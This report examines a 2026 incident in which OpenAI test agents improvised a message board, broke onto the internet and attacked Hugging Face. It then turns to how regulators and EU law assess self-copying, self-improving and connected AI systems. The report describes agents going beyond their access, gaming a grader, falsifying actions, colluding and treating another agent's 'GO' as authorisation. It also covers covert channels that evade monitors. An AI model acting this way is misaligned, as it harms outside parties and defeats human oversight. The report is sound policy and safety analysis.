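Schmidt's worry makes more sense as a warning sign than as a test of whether communication is dangerous. Programs have exchanged data that people can't read for as long as computer networks have existed, and encryption protects bank payments. Two agents could also use English to plan a break-in. But if agents that used to write plain English switch to something else and nobody knows why, their operator should probably stop them and find out. An agent-only language like the one proposed on Moltbook would deserve the same response, even if a person had thought of it.

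A better test is whether somebody can monitor the exchange, which means working out what the agents passed to one another, and what they did as a result, soon enough to step in. An encrypted file meets this test if the operator holds the key. The agents' exchange in the Hugging Face incident does not, because they used a channel that OpenAI had not meant them to have. Plain English meets the test only if a person or program reads it.

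That last requirement is hard to meet. At ten seconds each, reading Moltbook's 19 million comments would take one person more than 25 years of full-time work. In the same Noema interview, Schmidt said that human monitoring alone would be too hard and that the industry would end up with "AI checking AI". The result would then depend on the monitor. The agents may get better at hiding things than the monitor is at finding them, as Motwani and colleagues feared, or the monitor may collude with the agents. People may therefore be unable to monitor an exchange after the next upgrade even if they can monitor it this year, so an operator would have to repeat the test whenever the agents or the monitor changes.

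A monitor also has to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the boundary between them as an unsolved problem in this field, and the favours in Choudhury's experiment are borderline cases. Whether one agent's edit to its own file is helpful or harmful depends on who else relies on that file, which the messages may never mention. A monitor would therefore need to see the agents' actions and their effects as well as their messages. Even that would not be enough to detect subliminal learning, because the student's behaviour may change only after training, when the exchange is over. The developer can detect the change only by testing the student.

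## What does access to the internet add?

Internet access lets an agent reach other people's computers, accounts and money. Developers seldom grant all this access at once, and each further level makes new kinds of harm possible. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI started near the lowest level of access and got into another company's systems within days.

### Five levels of access

| Access | What the agent can do | Harm this makes possible |
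|---|---|---|
| None | Work on files in its sandbox | Wrong or manipulative answers |
| Downloads through an intermediary | Request software from a service inside the company | Attacks on that service, and contact with other agents that use it |
| Reading the web | Open public pages | Finding leaked passwords, obeying planted instructions, leaking data |
| Acting through accounts | Send email, post, edit files, buy things | Fraud, and misuse of anything the account can reach |
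| Spending money and renting computers | Pay for services and start new machines | Running programs the operator doesn't know about, including copies of a model |

The second level is less safe than it looks. Coding agents need software packages written by other people, so companies often run a service that fetches approved packages for them. This service is connected to the internet, and a flaw in it can give the offline agents access too. Agents that share the service may also detect one another.

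An agent with permission only to read the web may still be able to publish, because every request for a page also sends information out. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example of a web address that contains the answer to one test question and a request for the answer to another. Anyone who can see the list of requested addresses can read the message.

AI systems that act through users' accounts are no longer unusual. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both personal agents for consumers, already work through the accounts their users connect. A rule that applied to every system with this much access would cover all such assistants, even those built on weak models.

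The last level matters most for self-copying, because an agent that can rent a processor doesn't need to break into anyone's machine.

### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both from 26 August 2026, give the fullest account of the July incident. The second report draws on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. The three took no payment, but OpenAI could redact their report. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

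OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve hidden data called a flag. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and were supposed to work separately. They had no internet access, but they could download packages through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran on its own machines. This put them at the second level of access.

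About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not give access to the flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join these discussions.

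### Two months of warnings

The behaviour began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a file of protein data, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

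By 26 May, agents had used information on this improvised message board to help find a flaw in Artifactory that let them onto the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The people who would later handle the security response did not learn how important this was.

On 27 June a security tool warned of suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

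A week later the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. This time the investigators found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service. OpenAI blocked the route they had used and rebuilt Artifactory, which also erased the board. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC.

OpenAI had removed one means of access, but the agents still tended to look for others. OpenAI's training had probably strengthened that tendency. The research model was partly trained while the board and the internet connection were available, and OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by tampering with the systems around them. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Access during training can therefore affect what a model does even after the developer removes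 that access.

### From a request for help to an attack

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined it and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

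The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's grader checked only the flags, so the agents could have submitted them and passed. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent the next few days trying to defeat this nonexistent check.

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold information about the grader. On 10 July one of them found 14 working logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. Early the next day the same agent found a flaw in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. Hundreds of agents then left their other projects, and about 700 took part in the attack overall. They ran commands on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they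 went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

Most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The article quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that the agent had run every destructive command to the company's cloud services as a simulation. He thought it "wasn’t trying to break things".

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Some of these agents apparently did not identify this as a deliberate block by people. One attributed the error message to maintenance or an overloaded service and chose to wait.

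Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where unusual activity set off an alert on 19 July. The following day, investigators found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, and Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI (2026)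 disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

The alert of 19 July came about 11 days after agents had regained internet access, and almost eight weeks after they had first gained it. Even the shorter period is slightly longer than the ten days a company typically takes to detect an intrusion, although the intruders in this case were agents from OpenAI's own test.

### Why agents joined

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited access to the grader or information about it as a reason for joining, and 89 cited solutions or other agents' records. Sixty-six were looking for logins or infrastructure that might be generally useful. Only 25 were following an assignment, and 21 mentioned helping the others. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely.

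Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. Between three and six agents in all the transcripts considered alerting a person, and none did.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and refused to join. Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into giving access).

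An agent could also set aside its doubts when another agent told it to act. One agent held back because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool for groups of agents, and it believes they came to cooperate even where nobody had provided the tool.

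The 66 agents looking for generally useful access are some of the best evidence so far for part of the instrumental convergence thesis, because they had the narrow goal of passing a test but sought resources that would help with many goals. The agents showed much less sign of a drive to survive. Many volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, and one coordinator told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". This fits Bostrom's suggestion that an artificial agent need not value its own survival if others carry on towards the same goal. Another, simpler explanation is that many volunteers had concluded they would fail the test anyway.

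### What the group could do that single agents could not

The clearest example is an experiment on the grader. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could learn from its own submission how the grading worked. With a message board, an agent could leave behind a small program that reported to the others after the agent's run ended. One such program revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader, though the agent that set it up gained nothing from this.

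The agents also passed work to one another. The board's founder had a limited budget, so it gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

Sharing helps most when an attack needs several discoveries in a row. Suppose getting into a system takes four steps, and each agent has a 1 in 200 chance of working out any one of them. An agent on its own completes all four with a probability of (1/200)⁴, or 1 in 1.6 billion. Even with 700 agents working separately, the chance that any of them gets in is below one in two million. If they share every discovery, the chance that at least one of them solves a given step is:

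1 − (199/200)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

The group therefore has a chance of about 0.97⁴, or 89%, of completing all four steps. These numbers are invented, and the real advantage would be smaller because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. But the example shows why a test of one isolated agent can badly underestimate what many connected agents can do.

The group was inefficient. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The group never found a general way to fool the grader in the period studied. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones that even long-running single agents probably could not have, but they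 did not test this, and they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Did any system copy itself?

Neither of the August reports describes an agent copying a model. The number of agents grew because OpenAI launched more of them. The phrase "self-migrating command-and-control" in Hugging Face's first notice refers to the channel through which an attacker sends instructions to machines it has taken over. Moving that channel from one public website to another does not move or copy the model.

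The attack nevertheless continued beyond the run of any individual agent. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. The earlier agents did not have to be running for this to work. Ending such an incident therefore requires removing what the agents have stored as well as stopping them.

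Because the agents had not copied themselves elsewhere, OpenAI could stop them by stopping its own test runs. A copy on someone else's hardware would have carried on. The agents also did not rewrite their own weights. The weight changes OpenAI describes came from its own training.

Communication and internet access were both central, but the agents had to get internet access themselves by finding previously unknown flaws in an internal service. Lists of red lines usually include this hacking skill as a separate item from copying and self-improvement.

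### A warning, or ordinary bad security?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out such an attack. On this view, the incident matters because hundreds of agents took up an attack nobody had asked for and continued even though many of them recognised that it was not permitted.

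SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack's methods were familiar and only its speed and autonomy were new. It recommends the usual remedies, such as isolating any system that runs code and giving each account as little access as possible. OpenAI had made several avoidable mistakes, including giving many agents one shared login and not running its monitor of agents' reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

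The test's design also made trouble more likely, because OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks and very large budgets, with the usual safeguards off. When it later added the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. Even that reduction may not be enough at this scale. It took only one agent to start the message board, and if the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, up to seven of the 700 would have remained.

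Bad security explains how the agents got out better than why they tried. The whole incident is hard to blame on an artificial hacking test, because the first notes came from agents with ordinary tasks and missing files, and customers also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible. But the incident also falls well short of the worst fears about loss of control. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. About 7% of the transcripts contain actions that agents had falsified, but those found were small experiments meant to help fool the grader. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the incident looks more like a "deviation" than a "bounded" loss of control, since people contained it without enormous cost.

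In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins gives another reason for scepticism, calling OpenAI's first announcement primarily public relations. A company that sells AI can benefit from news that its models are formidable hackers, but Hugging Face had reported the break-in before it knew who was responsible. Hutchins also points out that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone. California's law on advanced AI did not apply either, and legislators have since proposed new bills.

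### Other incidents in 2026

Other cases make the July attack look less like a one-off. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents in a separate training job used exposed logins to set up a relay on Hugging Face's website that let them reach other sites. OpenAI found no connection between this and the July attack. During that attack, agents also got into four accounts at four other services, and OpenAI found a few more such cases in other tests.

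OpenAI's agents have used outside websites as message boards too. Researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising several kinds of board since at least May, and agents from other companies have reportedly done the same. Anthropic has disclosed four containment incidents from 2026, and Meta has disclosed a case.

Another incident, in September, took two and a half hours to stop. Agents can do a lot in that time. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys within two hours and 40 minutes of the first alert, and responders did not begin to stop the test runs until almost three hours after that. Under new rules, OpenAI expects staff who receive the most serious kind of alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

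## How can a regulator tell which systems have these capabilities?

OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet almost eight weeks before the company traced the Hugging Face attack to them, even though they were running on its own machines. A regulator starts with much less information than OpenAI had. It can ask how much computing power went into a model, test what the model can do, require a list of what each product lets the model access, and collect incident reports, but developers hold most of the evidence for all four methods.

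### Training compute

The usual measure of a model's size for legal purposes is the number of arithmetic operations its training takes, and 10²⁶ is a common threshold. By a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each fragment of text the model reads. A model with 27 billion parameters and 30 trillion fragments of training text would therefore need:

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴

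That is about a twentieth of the threshold. But a model with 27 billion parameters copied itself from server to server in Palisade's demonstration, so a threshold of 10²⁶ is far too high to identify every model that can replicate.

Compute is still a very useful measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, while capabilities can be tested only once a model exists. A compute threshold also exempts small companies and covers the largest projects, where new abilities have often appeared first. Leading companies usually keep the figure secret from competitors, though the owner of the data centre may be able to estimate it.

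The bigger problem is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is less than the 27-billion-parameter model in the example needs now. A fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models each year.

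This has already begun to happen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Some of them were among the most capable models in the world when they came out. But a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above that threshold.

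IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, this tenfold cut from 10²⁶ offsets only about 15 months of progress. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more models that have no dangerous capabilities.

A threshold for one training run also leaves out the computing power that a company uses for experiments, which matters more for recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, a company that quadrupled its research compute and changed nothing else would progress about 1.87 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's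 recent acceleration, compared with METR's guess of 80%, and favours rules that restrict research compute. However, outsiders can see only the total spent on compute. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but doesn't show how much of it went on research.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

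OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss instead of compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his proposal, in which companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures what training achieved, so better algorithms don't make a loss limit obsolete as they do a compute limit.

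But because loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training by reward, ranking models by loss can put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on the capability index that Anthropic uses, while OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. IT之家 reports that Kaplan also worries such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks that testers run after all training is finished.

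### Why a low test score proves little

Someone has to give a model the task and watch the result to find out whether it can copy itself or do AI research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to fill the role that proposed rules would give them. Most of the difficulties have since worsened.

If a model copies itself during a test, that is good evidence that it can. If it fails, the tester still has to find out whether it lacked the ability, lacked the right tools or didn't try.

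The software used to run a model greatly affects how well it performs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best agent software from outside developers raised average success on SWE-bench by almost 40%, compared with the best model in a basic setup. New models in that basic setup had not matched the previous generation's best agent. A test on release day may therefore underestimate what customers will get from the same model a few months later. The institute acknowledges that its own results may generally be too low.

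Testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and only the developer can supply one for a closed model.

A model might also fail on purpose. The institute found that some models could hide their abilities when told to, but it had no evidence of models doing this spontaneously. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked for this in GPT-5 by having another AI review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it also found many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about whether the results could be misleading.

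That approach works only while a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat clean-looking reasoning as proof that a model did its best.

### When the tests run out

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Once models could do nearly all of them, the estimates depended on a handful of hard tasks. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). If a law had imposed duties on models with a time horizon of at least 24 hours, a regulator could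 not have told from that estimate whether the duties applied to Opus 4.6.

Harder tests are expensive because people have to do the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. If two people attempt each task, that takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars before anyone has tested a model.

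METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, but do worse on tasks that depend on judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to research next takes similar judgment, so automatically graded tests miss a part of AI research that matters for self-improvement.

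Trends in AI capability are easier to measure than levels, which creates a further difficulty for regulators. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 20 hours could then really be 9 hours or 46, which is accurate enough for a forecast but a poor basis for a legal threshold.

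A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Benchmarks can also make models look better than they are at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours, well short of METR's 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as evidence that benchmark-based forecasts are badly misleading. This is a good objection to using time horizons to measure self-improvement, since real research is messy, but a weaker one to tests of copying, because a worm can fail at most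 machines and still spread.

Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none of METR's original tasks involved other agents. For a regulator's purposes, this omission biases the tasks the other way. Working with others usually makes a task harder, but it also lets agents pool their discoveries, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, so testers should examine groups as well.

### Ability and tendency

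Testing for tendencies is harder still, because the behaviour may be rare. Suppose a model tries to break out of its sandbox in one run out of 10,000. A tester who watches 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts. The tester would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Customers who start a million runs would get about 100 attempts.

The model may also behave better because it recognises the test. Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fall from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that these results are hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise evaluations. The larger models may score lower because they have better tendencies or because they are better at spotting the test.

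A model's tendencies also depend on the product it is used in, as OpenAI found when it added ChatGPT's instructions and software to its hacking test. A regulator therefore can't safely assume that a score from one setup applies to another.

### What a system can reach

A regulator can usually start checking for internet access and links to other systems with a list of the tools, accounts, network permissions and message channels that a product gives its model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on the EU's code of practice, separates the evidence in roughly this way, listing self-replication, self-improvement and automated AI research as capabilities, and tool use and interaction with other AI systems as affordances. It lists collusion with other AI systems separately, as a propensity, since a permitted channel doesn't show how agents will use it.

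| What the regulator wants to know | Where to look first | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Can it copy itself? | Tests on machines with realistic defences | Ability that better tools would bring out |
| Can it improve itself or build a successor? | Research tasks, and records of who did the work | Judgment that is hard to score |
| Can it reach the internet? | Tools, accounts and network permissions | A flaw in a permitted service |
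| Can it exchange messages with other systems? | Configured channels and shared storage | Notes left in a place meant for something else |

In an honest list for its hacking test, OpenAI would have written that the agents had no internet access and could download software packages through Artifactory. An inspector would have needed to ask what Artifactory could connect to, and whether agents that shared its login could leave files for one another. A useful declaration must therefore include indirect connections, and the regulator should compare it with records of network traffic.

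The developer often can't supply a full list of the tools and accounts a system can use. A company that builds a product on someone else's model decides which tools to connect, and the user of a personal assistant decides which accounts to link. The list can also go out of date within hours, whereas changing a capability usually takes more training or new software.

Under METR's example framework, developers would run at least a light set of tests before giving a model new tools or opening it to new teams. They would also test after each later stage of training and whenever "effective compute" doubles. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra processors. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, effective compute doubles about every 4.6 months even without new hardware.

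### Incident reports

Reports can reveal a route that no tester thought of and that isn't on any list. They are especially useful when both sides file them. In July, a regulator with records from both Hugging Face and OpenAI might have traced the attack sooner than either company did.

Companies can only report incidents they notice, so counting reports can reward companies that don't look for them. If one company has 10 incidents and detects 90% of them, it reports nine. Another that has 30 and detects 20% reports six, so it looks safer despite having three times as many incidents. Regulators would need to know how each company monitors its agents before comparing the totals.

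Reporting rules also don't cover anything that falls outside the threshold that triggers them. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Even good reporting comes too late to prevent the first irreversible failure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have started to let outsiders examine some of this evidence directly. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require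 narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level of access, at which evaluators would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

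OpenAI followed in mid-November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR worked under such terms during its eleven-week review at Anthropic. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see how much was missing, but they still had to trust METR's judgment.

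Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but companies still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the arrangement as far less independent than bank examination.

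Anthropic withholds some information because it would help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive. These are much stronger reasons to withhold it from the public than from a regulator that can keep it confidential. A government examiner with a legal right of access could read what Anthropic removed from METR's report without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

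## What do current laws and company policies require?

The European Union and California both have detailed laws on advanced AI, but neither forbids developers from building a model that can copy or improve itself. The laws require large developers to look for such dangers, write down how they will address them and report some accidents. Because developers set most of the limits themselves, their own safety policies matter almost as much as the laws.

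### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI, but a separate part covers general-purpose models. The strictest duties in that part apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their failures could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can add models below that threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include how autonomous a model is and which tools it can use.

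Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks, and autonomy and access to tools as factors that affect the risk. Recitals explain a law's purpose and are not binding. The binding duties are in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

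Small models can fall outside these duties. A model the size of the one that copied itself in Palisade's demonstration may take about half of 10²⁵ operations to train. Article 55 does not apply to the developer of such a model unless the Commission designates it.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in a code that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies can follow the code to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek are not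 on the Commission's list of signatories either. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

The safety chapter sorts the behaviours into capabilities, propensities and affordances:

| Behaviour | How the Code classifies it |
|---|---|
| Copying itself | Capability |
| Improving itself, or automating AI research | Capability |
| Using online services and other tools | Using tools is a capability, while access to tools and computing power is an affordance |
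| Dealing with other AI systems | Collusion and conflict are propensities, while access to other systems and interaction with them count as affordances or other risk sources |

The Code does not ban anything on this list. Companies have to treat each item as a possible source of large-scale harm.

If a signatory finds that its new model can copy itself to a poorly secured server, it must work out how this could lead to loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. The other three are cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. The company then estimates the risk and compares it with the limits in its own safety framework. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Otherwise, it may release the model even though the model can copy itself.

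The company therefore both sets the limit and measures its models against it. Its framework must define levels of risk, justify them and describe the safeguards that each would need. It must also estimate when the company's models will pass the highest level they have reached so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

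A signatory must give its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must also give the office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. The company may black out parts of the report only if national security law requires it to.

The Code also requires a signatory to update its report if access to more tools, including the internet, would materially change what a model can do or reach. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the new version. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models, so a company must consider that a model might copy its own weights out of secure storage.

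If a model does this, or contributes to another serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days to report it. It has two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which for the Hugging Face attack would have been 20 July. The deadline therefore puts little pressure on a company to notice quickly, and OpenAI had taken weeks to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

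### What the Commission can enforce

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, order safeguards, have a model withdrawn from the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission prefers to start with informal technical talks and may use its formal powers if those are not enough.

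The Commission's tests may include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A regulation in force since 10 August covers how companies must provide access and how the Commission chooses outside experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 on its AI safety team, Soares reported. The Commission also announced a confidential channel for company employees to report violations in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

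The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after the office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. On 9 October the scientific panel that advises the European Commission held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor models.

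Uuk reports that the Commission was still gathering information in late November. By then it had asked both companies for more details: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Does the AI Act apply during testing?

The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing its models, and the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the law very clearly does not apply to such work. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as one a company has put into service.

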